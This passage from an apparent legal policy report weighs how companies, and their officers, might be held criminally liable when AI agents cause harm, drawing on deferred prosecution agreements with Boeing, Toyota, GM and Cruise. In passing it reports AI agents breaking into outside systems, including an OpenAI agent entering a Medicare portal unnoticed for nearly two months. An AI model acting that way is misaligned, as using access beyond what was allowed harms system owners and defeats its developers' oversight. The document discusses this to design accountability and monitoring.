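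Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has proposed a different way to hold a company criminally liable without a guilty individual. In September 2026, while his office was investigating OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, he called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. He argued that companies must answer for how they design and control their technology (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). The proposal would cover companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings (WUWF, *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). A court could impose large fines, order payments to victims, appoint a monitor or suspend the company's activity in the state.

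Practical control is a sensible test of who should answer for a chatbot, and it resembles Mihailis Diamantis's test for treating an algorithm as an employee. But it does not settle whether a careful company is guilty. Without a defence for reasonable precautions, the Florida rule would reproduce the main fault of the American rule, under which a company's testing does not protect it at trial. Florida's legislature is not due to hold its next regular session until March 2027, so the proposal is unlikely to become law before then.

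Some US senators from both parties have also backed new liability for AI companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would make it a crime to develop or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct or that it encourages suicide or violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $100,000. A month earlier, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring civil claims over defective AI products.

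The GUARD Act deals with fault more neatly than the other proposals. It attaches the guilty mind to the decision to offer a risky product, so nobody has to prove what the company thought about a particular conversation. A similar offence for agents might punish a company that gave an agent live internet access while recklessly disregarding the chance that it would break into other people's systems. A familiar problem with recklessness is that the offence would cover a company that had seen such break-ins but probably not one that had never looked for them.

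### What counts as a reasonable step?

A defence of reasonable steps improves safety only if companies believe it can succeed. In the earlier worked example, testing raised a laboratory's expected penalty from 2.0 to 3.6. Suppose that only a laboratory that tests has any chance of persuading a court that it took reasonable steps. Its expected penalty falls below 2.0 once that chance exceeds about 44 per cent, and the chance must be higher still to cover the cost of testing. If lawyers expect juries to treat every break-in as proof of carelessness, laboratories again have a reason not to test. The Skansen case is a discouraging precedent because the company reported itself and was still convicted.

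Juries could easily make that mistake. The invented laboratory can expect ten intrusions in 100,000 runs. If it installs a monitor that stops nine out of ten, it can expect one, and the chance of at least one is still about 63 per cent. It would more likely than not be in court despite having removed 90 per cent of the danger, so the intrusion itself should count for very little as evidence about its precautions.

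For ordinary fraud, the British government's guidance sets out six principles for reasonable procedures, including risk assessment, training and regular review. The advice works because fraud changes fairly slowly, though the law firm Hogan Lovells tells clients to update their procedures for forged documents and fake voices or videos made with AI. AI laboratories have a much harder time keeping procedures up to date. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that, according to Burke, exploiting a security flaw now takes about ten hours with AI, down from roughly two and a half years. A laboratory that reviewed its defences once a month might have looked diligent a few years ago, but may not now. Good tests can also fail, as Anthropic's did before its models' break-ins.

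A fixed list of approved tests would give developers certainty, but it would soon be out of date, and a company could pass every test while knowing of a danger the list left out. An open standard avoids these problems, but it leaves the jury to choose between experts, probably two years after the event and with methods that nobody had at the time. The court should judge a developer's steps to prevent harm by what the developer knew or could have found out when it acted, so a technique published in September should not count against a run in June.

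Some reasonable steps hardly depend on the state of the art. A laboratory can read its logs promptly, stop a run when an alarm goes off, retest when a model becomes noticeably more capable, check its own systems after a competitor discloses a break-in, and record why it chose one test over another. OpenAI might have called expert witnesses to defend its choice of monitoring software in June 2026, but it would have had more trouble defending nearly two months in which nobody noticed the access.

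For everything else, the regulator's standards could serve as evidence of what was reasonable without deciding the case, much as common practice does in a negligence trial. That depends on officials who can keep the standards current. The government plans to have its AI Safety Institute evaluate models independently, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the capable people will come from. PM&C accepts that developers know their own models best, and OpenAI has offered to help Australia work out how companies should identify and disclose this kind of behaviour. The offer is worth taking up, but if the regulator has no experts to check the advice, the companies facing prosecution will in effect define a reasonable step.

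## Do deferred prosecution agreements change how companies handle safety?

A company accused of failing to prevent harm can defend its precautions before a jury, but large companies rarely go to trial. American and British prosecutors often settle with them through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they charge the company but suspend the case while it pays, cooperates and reforms. If the company keeps its promises for a set period, prosecutors drop the charge. Toyota, General Motors and Boeing all signed such agreements after fatal accidents involving their products. Their records are probably the best available test of whether the threat of prosecution improves how a company handles danger.

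### From charge to dismissal

Boeing's agreement of January 2021, over the 737 MAX airliner, shows the usual American steps.

1. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed the agreement in court the same day.
2. Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer signed a statement of facts admitting everything that prosecutors would have had to prove.
3. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. According to the legal publisher PubKGroup, this consisted of a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of people killed in two crashes.
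4. Boeing promised a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud. Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge* adds that it had to meet prosecutors every quarter and report to them every year.
5. Many agreements also require a monitor, an independent person who checks that the reforms are real. Boeing's did not, because prosecutors thought the misconduct was not pervasive.
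6. After three years, prosecutors had six months to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises. If it had, they would ask the court to dismiss the charge. If not, they could prosecute and use Boeing's admissions against it.

The threat of prosecution comes from respondeat superior, under which one employee's crime can be enough to convict an American company. Companies sign deferred prosecution agreements because a convicted company can lose government contracts and customers as well as being fined. Prosecutors also have reasons to avoid a conviction. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002, and thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

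### What a judge can check

American judges have little say over these agreements. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held in 2023 that trial judges have no authority to review the substance of the agreements. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to dismiss the charge when an agreement ends, but the judge must normally presume that the prosecutors are acting in good faith.

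In Britain, a judge must approve a deferred prosecution agreement before it takes effect. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, prosecutors must satisfy the judge that the agreement is in the interests of justice and its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The first hearing is private, but a judge who approves an agreement gives reasons in public.

The case of Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, tested this system in January 2017. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) accused the company of committing twelve offences, including conspiracy to corrupt and failure to prevent bribery, over more than two decades in several countries. Rolls-Royce had not reported itself, and the SFO began asking questions after allegations appeared online. The company then cooperated to an unusual degree, handing over internal findings that it might have kept confidential. The judge, Sir Brian Leveson, approved a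 payment of about £497 million plus the SFO's costs, which reflected a 50% discount on the penalty.

Leveson wrote that he first wondered when any company would be prosecuted if Rolls-Royce was not. He approved the agreement because of the company's cooperation, its new leadership and the harm that a conviction would do to people who had played no part in the wrongdoing. His reasons are published, so critics can read them even if they disagree. The judge's independence has limits, though, because both sides want approval and nobody in court argues against it. No British judge is publicly known to have refused an agreement.

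Australia has no deferred prosecution scheme. The government introduced bills to create one in 2017 and 2019, but both lapsed. Supporters hoped companies would confess to bribery that investigators would otherwise never find, while opponents thought the scheme would let rich companies buy their way out of a conviction. In 2020, the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended that judges oversee any such agreements and publish their reasons in open court. When Parliament created the offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery in 2024, it did not include deferred prosecution.

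### The price of a tolerant culture

Under American law, a company's culture counts in setting its fine but not in deciding its guilt. The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges consult but need not follow, have taken culture into account since 1991. A judge starts with a base fine, which usually reflects the company's gain or the loss it caused, and multiplies it according to a culpability score.

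Every company starts with five points. A company with at least 5,000 employees gets five more, and one with 1,000 to 4,999 gets four more, if a top executive took part in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it, or if managers with substantial authority tolerated it throughout the organisation. An effective compliance programme, which requires the company to promote a culture of obeying the law, takes off three points. Reporting the offence promptly, before an investigation or disclosure is imminent, takes off five if the company also cooperates fully and accepts responsibility.

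The table applies these rules to a company with more than 5,000 employees and an illustrative base fine of $100 million.

| Situation | Score | Multiplier | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers widely tolerated the offence | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 to 4 | $200–400 million |
| Managers did not tolerate it, but the company had no effective programme | 5 | 1 to 2 | $100–200 million |
| The company had an effective programme | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $40–80 million |
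| It had an effective programme and reported itself | 5 − 3 − 5 = −3 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $5–20 million |

A company in the first situation can rarely get credit for its programme. If managers with substantial authority took part in the offence or condoned it, the programme is presumed ineffective under the guidelines unless the company proves otherwise. Such a company could still halve its fine, to between $100 million and $200 million, by reporting itself.

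These discounts partly answer Jennifer Arlen's objection that a company may be worse off for testing its own conduct. In the earlier example, testing was worthwhile only if it cut a laboratory's penalty from 100 to below about 56. If the testing counts as an effective programme, the fine falls to 40. But if half of the original 100 was lost contracts and damaged reputation, which a judge cannot reduce, the laboratory that tested faces 70. Its expected penalty is then about 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the laboratory that did not test. A deferred prosecution agreement can also reduce the lost contracts and reputational damage, because it avoids a conviction.

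The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received credit for an effective compliance programme. Some companies with good programmes probably never reached sentencing because prosecutors declined to charge them or offered an agreement. Even so, compliance officers have few examples to show directors of a programme reducing a fine.

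### What prosecutors ask

Prosecutors' judgement of a compliance programme therefore matters more than the sentencing credit. The Justice Department's general guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, tells them to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough money and authority, and whether it works in practice. They look at whether managers' pay rewards or discourages misconduct, whether staff trust the reporting channels, and how the company responded to earlier problems.

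In September 2024 the department added questions about AI. Prosecutors may ask:

- how the company identifies the legal risks of the AI it uses, and who is responsible for them;
- what controls ensure that a system does only what the company intended;
- what standard of human decision-making the company uses to judge the system's output;
- how quickly staff can detect and correct a decision that conflicts with the company's values.

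OpenAI would have found the last question awkward, since it took nearly two months to notice that its agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal. But the department wrote these questions mainly for ordinary businesses that use AI, such as a bank that screens payments with it. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". SI is short for super intelligence, which the department seems to use as a name for AI in general. The department now plainly has AI laboratories in mind too.

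In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division also became more lenient, promising not to prosecute companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. It told prosecutors to appoint a monitor only when the expected benefit justifies the cost and disruption.

### Toyota and General Motors

Toyota was the first large carmaker to sign a deferred prosecution agreement over safety. It admitted misleading American consumers and its regulator about two defects that could make cars accelerate unexpectedly, and in March 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* describes the monitor's job as overseeing the company's public statements and its reporting of safety issues.

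The monitor had a narrow job, examining how Toyota communicated about danger and shared accident information internally, but not how it designed cars. When Toyota (2014) announced the agreement, it listed improvements it had already made, including better quality control and an extra four weeks in the development of each new vehicle. The extra weeks matter for safety because they reduce the pressure to launch. But the monitor had not yet started work, so Toyota must have made these changes for other reasons, such as its recalls, lawsuits and bad publicity, and perhaps the investigation itself. The monitoring ended on 7 August 2017, and the next day prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charge, according to Automotive Fleet.

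General Motors signed a deferred prosecution agreement in September 2015. A faulty ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. A compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths. The company admitted concealing the defect from its regulator and misleading consumers, paid $900 million and accepted a monitor. The charge was dismissed in 2018.

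In 2014, an internal investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas had already described the company's culture. He reported that staff had a name, the "GM nod", for meetings in which everyone agreed to a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out. Responsibility for the switch had passed between committees for years. An AI laboratory's records might show something quite similar, with many people aware of part of a problem and nobody in charge of solving it.

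General Motors' later record is discouraging. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, its self-driving unit, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had just struck, and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise's report to the same regulator left out key details. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with a $500,000 fine, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had its own managers and engineers, so this doesn't prove that the parent company's reforms failed. But General Motors had spent three years under a monitor for misleading the regulator about safety, and it had not passed that lesson on to its subsidiary.

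Cruise is also the nearest thing to an AI developer that has signed such an agreement, since its cars used trained models to recognise their surroundings. No company that trains general-purpose models appears to have signed one. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, states that prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation. They did not charge Cruise over the crash itself. A month later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, so the agreement had little chance to change how Cruise worked.

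### What Boeing admitted

Boeing's case was also about deception. The company wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the 737 MAX cheaply. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required only "Level B" training, pilots could complete it on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" training would have required expensive sessions in a flight simulator.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose of the aircraft down. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS would operate only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to almost the whole range of flying speeds. It disclosed the change to the FAA staff who assessed whether the aircraft was airworthy, but not to the separate group that decided on training. In November 2016 one of Boeing's technical pilots came across the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators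 (unknowingly)". The two of them then knowingly kept the change from the training group. Two years earlier the same pilot had written that he would get the blame if Boeing lost Level B.

Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The Fifth Circuit later attributed them to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. In 2021 Boeing said that the conduct did not reflect "the culture or character of our company", and prosecutors relied on much the same view when they decided not to require a monitor.

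### The promise about culture

In the agreement, Boeing promised to make "a culture of ethics and compliance with the law" part of its everyday work. On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that bolts had been missing and no record of anyone removing the panel in the factory. On 14 May prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement.

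The prosecutors set out their reasons a year later, in an attachment to the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). They acknowledged that Boeing had appointed its first global chief compliance officer, trained staff to be open with regulators and tightened its rules on communicating with them. But Boeing had not extended its anti-fraud work to its factories, whose construction records it relies on to tell the FAA that each aircraft is safe to fly.

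- Workers often completed assembly steps out of order, which makes defects more likely. Boeing's own assessments had identified the danger, but senior executives put keeping aircraft moving through the factory first.
- Staff removed parts without creating the record that would ensure someone put them back properly. Boeing received numerous reports of this.
- Some workers marked tasks as complete when they were not. Boeing received hundreds of reports about such marks and responded with training, but did not check well enough whether the training worked.

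Boeing never admitted the breach, and the document presents these findings as the prosecutors' own view. No court tested them, because the agreement left the decision to the prosecutors' sole discretion. Still, American prosecutors enforced a promise about culture against one of the country's largest manufacturers, while Australian prosecutors have hardly used the corporate-culture statute they have had since 2001. The American prosecutors could do this because the promise was contractual, so they did not have to link the culture to a particular offence or show what state of mind it proved.

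The compliance department had played no part in the safety assessments, so nobody doing them considered that rushed work might produce false records. An AI laboratory could easily divide its work in the same way, with lawyers checking what it tells governments and researchers reading the logs that would show whether those statements are true.

### Boeing's safety culture in 2024

In February 2024, as the agreement was ending, an independent panel ordered by Congress reported on Boeing's safety culture. It had reviewed 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and conducted more than 250 interviews at six sites. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* contains the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

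The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but they were complicated and changed constantly, and many employees did not understand their own part in them. Interviewees doubted that they could report a problem openly without suffering for it. Boeing had reorganised the unit that certifies aircraft on the FAA's behalf to protect its staff from interference, but managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough decisions. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the FAA accepted every recommendation, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

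These findings do not rule out that the agreement made a difference, because the panel covered the whole period since 2009 and did not compare the company before and after 2021. The culture may have been worse to begin with. But after three years of promising prosecutors a better culture, some Boeing staff were still afraid to speak up. The agreement seems to have had the most effect on its main subject, how Boeing's staff communicated with regulators.

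### A guilty plea and a second agreement

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas rejected the deal that December. OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024) reports that he objected because the deal gave the court too small a part in choosing and supervising the monitor, and because it applied the Justice Department's diversity policy to the choice. He later added that Boeing could have vetoed the government's candidate.

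O'Connor set a trial date, but in May 2025 prosecutors made a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing. The agreement contains similar promises but leaves no charge pending in court. The table compares the terms of the three deals.

| | Agreement of 2021 | Plea of 2024 (rejected) | Agreement of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
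| Outside supervision | None | Independent monitor | Consultant hired by Boeing |
| Length | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 2 years |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | No fixed sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |

Boeing also agreed in 2025 to pay another $444.5 million to the families and to have its directors meet them. Its 2021 and 2025 penalties together equal the top of the range under the sentencing guidelines. The top is twice the bottom for any company with a culpability score of at least one, so Boeing had paid the minimum in 2021. Failing to keep its promises raised its fine from the bottom of the range to the top, an increase of a little more than one day of its 2024 revenue.

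Prosecutors then asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he agreed with much of what the families opposing dismissal had argued. A year earlier, the government had insisted that Boeing could not fix its own "corporate criminal culture" without a monitor, but it now trusted Boeing to choose its own consultant. O'Connor called the claim that prosecutors might lose at trial "unserious", given Boeing's signed confession, and found that the agreement failed to secure "the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

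On 6 November 2025 he granted the dismissal anyway. Under Fifth Circuit precedent, a judge who disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest must still grant a dismissal unless they have acted in bad faith or failed to give proper reasons.

The families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had properly consulted them about the new agreement. The court would not consider their challenge to the 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, and said it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called the challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court refused to rehear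 the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The families do not seem to have appealed further.

Boeing's second agreement runs until at least May 2027. Prosecutors can bring the charge back if they decide that Boeing has broken the agreement, but the company has good reason to doubt that they would. A British judge would at least have had to find the first agreement fair before it took effect, and to consider an application over its breach.

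### Do companies that sign offend again?

Three carmakers and an aircraft manufacturer are too few to settle the general question, and larger studies have mostly looked at the terms of agreements. Brandon Garrett, an American law professor, collected 255 federal agreements from 2001 to 2012 for *Too Big to Jail* (2014) and found that only about a quarter required a monitor. Wulf Kaal and Timothy Lacine, in a 2014 article, examined 271 agreements from 1993 to 2013 and found that most required changes to corporate governance, such as new duties for the board or stronger compliance staff. These studies show that prosecutors ask for reform, but the required changes may be cosmetic.

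The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2009 that the Justice Department had no way of measuring whether its agreements worked. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That figure is worrying, but it doesn't show what share of companies that sign agreements offend again. Very large companies may also settle repeatedly because they have more employees who might commit a crime and more investigators watching them.

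Comparing companies that sign agreements with companies that are convicted does not show whether agreements reduce reoffending, because prosecutors choose which companies get one. Suppose that 5 per cent of well-run companies and 25 per cent of badly run ones offend again, whatever the prosecutors decide. Prosecutors offer agreements to 100 companies, 75 of them well run, and convict another 100, of which only 25 are well run. About 10 of the companies that signed will offend again, against 20 of those convicted. Agreements would appear to halve reoffending even though they had no effect.

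Bias can also make the agreements look less effective than they are. A company with a monitor is more likely to find and report its next offence, so a good agreement may lead to a worse record. A convincing study would need to compare companies that differed only in the kind of settlement, but prosecutors do not assign settlements at random.

Jennifer Arlen and Marcel Kahan argued on theoretical grounds in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (2017) that prosecutors should impose internal reforms only when managers benefit personally from tolerating misconduct or from weak checks on it. Otherwise, they argued, a large enough fine gives the company reason to reform itself, and its managers know better than prosecutors how to do it. By this test, the case for imposing reforms on a laboratory is fairly strong if its managers earn bonuses or hold shares that gain value from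 launching a model before a competitor does, while the losses from an intrusion fall on the company later or on someone else.

### Terms for a laboratory

An agreement with an AI developer would have to reach its training and testing, since the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both began there. It might include terms like these:

- staff review the logs of any agent with internet access within a fixed number of days;
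- an alarm stops a run until a named manager gives written reasons for restarting it;
- the company tells the owner of any system that its models enter within a fixed time;
- a monitor with technical expertise, whom the company cannot veto, has access to unreleased models and can interview staff alone;
- the company does not punish anyone for giving the monitor relevant information, even if it is confidential.

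The monitor could also test the first term by adding staged intrusions to the logs and seeing whether anyone noticed. That would avoid Boeing's mistake of relying on training without properly checking whether it worked. If staff found only two of twenty staged intrusions, the laboratory could hardly argue that its review was effective. The terms should set results and leave the methods open, because AI changes so quickly that a monitoring tool named in the first year might be useless by the third.

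Laboratories would object to letting an outsider see their most valuable secrets. A duty of confidentiality would partly answer that objection, and Anthropic has already agreed to let METR examine its records for eight weeks. It would be harder to find monitors who understand the work and have no ties to the company or its competitors.

### The charge behind the promise

Suppose a conviction would cost a laboratory $2 billion in fines, lost contracts and lost customers. If its lawyers put the chance of conviction at 60 per cent, avoiding a trial is worth $1.2 billion, and the laboratory would accept expensive reforms. At 5 per cent, avoiding a trial is worth $100 million, and it would probably refuse a monitor who could delay a major training run. Signing an agreement would also make a later conviction much easier, because the laboratory's admissions would strengthen a weak case.

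Prosecutors also have to be willing to pursue the charge. They had a signed confession from Boeing and still preferred a second agreement to a trial. A company that expects prosecutors to avoid a trial will treat the payments as the real penalty and the promised reforms as negotiable.

American prosecutors don't have a strong case over an intrusion like the one in Australia, because the hacking statute requires an intention that nobody at the laboratory seems to have had. Their more credible threat is a charge of deceiving the authorities, which was central to all four safety cases, including Cruise's. If a laboratory knowingly gave investigators a false account of what its agent had done, prosecutors could charge it with that and use a deferred prosecution agreement to demand better testing and monitoring. An honest mistake would not be enough for such a charge. OpenAI later had to correct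 what its first email about the Medicare portal said about credentials, but nothing suggests that the security team knew the statement was wrong when it wrote the email.

This threat gives laboratories a reason to report truthfully, but also to report as little as the law allows. It works best alongside a firm duty to disclose incidents, which is still narrow in California and only under consideration in Australia. Australia's proposed failure-to-prevent offence would also give prosecutors a charge that fits the harm, but without a deferred prosecution scheme they would have no formal way to defer that charge in return for reforms.

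## Should individuals be punished as well as the company?

Boeing has agreed to two criminal penalties over the 737 MAX, but only one person has stood trial. That was Mark Forkner, the technical pilot who wrote that he had unknowingly lied to the regulator. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, his lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. No executive faced charges. The case supports both the complaint that the people who set a company's norms usually go unpunished and the opposite complaint that prosecutors who do charge individuals tend to pick someone junior.

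### Who pays a company's fine

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The American law professor John Coffee borrowed the line for the title of his 1981 article *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick*, about why fining companies so often fails.

One problem with fining only the company is that shareholders bear the fine, and workers can lose their jobs if it is very large, while the manager who took the risk may already have collected a bonus and left. Coffee also described a "deterrence trap". Suppose a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and has a less than 10 per cent chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $10 million to make the crime unprofitable on average, which is more than the company could pay.

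Toby Walsh, who wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI over the Medicare intrusion, told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). He concluded that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

Coffee worried that some companies would be too poor to pay a large enough fine, while Walsh worried that others would be too rich for a fine to deter them. Walsh's problem is easier to solve. Parliament could raise the maximum fine for the Australian access offence, and the EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. But Coffee's problem can also arise with a rich company when the potential gain is large and detection is unlikely. If a laboratory worth $1 trillion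 expected to gain $50 billion by skipping months of testing, and had a 3 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine needed to deter it would be about $1.7 trillion, more than the company is worth.

Coffee's own remedy was an "equity fine", under which the company gives new shares to a fund for victims. Texas puts OpenAI's value at more than $1.4 trillion, so 1 per cent of its shares would be worth about $14 billion, and the penalty would take no cash from the safety budget. It would also hurt managers who hold shares, though it would have much less effect on those who have sold them.

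### The person at the end of the chain

After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board had also blamed Vasquez, but it found failures in how Uber assessed risk and supervised its drivers, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture".

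In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the company that designed it. At a laboratory, that person would probably be whoever started the run.

In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), law professor Brandon Garrett found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of 306 cases in which a company signed a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement, and few of those charged were chief executives. Some of the executives who weren't charged may have known nothing, and Vasquez was not blameless. But it is worth asking whether the law could hold people liable if they had real power over a risk, without having to prove that they knew about each incident.

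### Officers who could have prevented it

Since 1943, American food and drug law has allowed courts to punish individuals for a company's violations. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below strength, but prosecutors did not show that Dotterweich knew. A jury convicted him but could not agree on the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich*, reasoning that Congress had put the risk of liability on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

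*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the same rule, now called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, to a much bigger business. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore one. Park received a letter about the Baltimore warehouse and learned that a vice president there was dealing with the problem, but inspectors found rodents again on their next visit. The jury convicted Park, and the court fined him a total of $250.

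The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction too. The prosecution had to prove that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to act has a defence. Penalties have since become heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg producer linked to nearly 2,000 cases of salmonella.

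If this rule covered a laboratory, senior managers would no longer benefit, as they do under British law, from not knowing what their agents are doing. A head of research could not plead ignorance as a defence, and so would want to hear bad news early. But the rule applies only to offences that require no guilty mind, and the hacking statutes require intention or knowledge, so Congress or Parliament would have to create a new offence.

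The doctrine would also suit AI developers less well than it suits warehouses. An officer who pays for pest control and checks the results can expect to keep pests out, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent with internet access will stay out of other people's systems. The "powerless" defence would hardly ever apply, because an executive can always prevent an intrusion by not running the agent. A careful executive could therefore go to prison for an accident that good testing had made rare. Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, which limits that danger but also makes it hard to measure the doctrine's effect on other executives.

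### Naming the responsible person in advance

After the 2008 crisis, banking regulators found that bank executives could plausibly blame committees or subordinates. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Regulators must approve senior managers before they take the job, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they took reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime started, so regulators must prove that they did not.

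Two penalties are especially relevant to AI laboratories. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. He was responsible for overseeing the supplier that ran the new system, and regulators decided that he had not properly checked whether the supplier was ready. TSB had already paid a fine of almost £49 million.

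Australia began a similar scheme for banks in 2018 and replaced it in 2024 with the Financial Accountability Regime, which now also covers insurers and pension funds. Regulators can disqualify executives, who can also lose deferred bonuses.

The evidence that these schemes work is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95 per cent of firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, though firms have a reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work. Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh, who interviewed people in Australian banks soon after the first scheme began, heard that executives were paying closer attention to risks in their own areas. There is no comparison group of similar banks without such a scheme, and regulators have punished very few people under either. The best argument for the schemes is that they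 require someone to think about who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

A rule requiring companies to name who is responsible for what would have helped in the Medicare case, because the laboratory would have had to name one person for its agents' internet access and another for reviewing their logs. Under the British attribution test for companies, a court has to work out afterwards who the senior manager was.

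### The suits against Sam Altman

Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, in a civil case separate from the state's criminal investigation. The Attorney General's complaint seeks to make Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" and for disregarding the risk to human life. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the claims against both defendants include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, while a fraud claim covers OpenAI alone. The state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

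Officers are not normally liable for a company's wrongs just because of their position. According to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, Florida's consumer law reaches officers who directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them. This test is harder to meet than the one in the Park case (see the table).

| | Responsible corporate officer | British senior-manager regime | Florida's consumer law |
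|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the wrong | Had the power to prevent it | Had written responsibility for that area | Directed or permitted it |
| Must the officer have known? | No | No | Yes |
| Possible result | Fine or prison | Fine or ban | Civil penalties and court orders |

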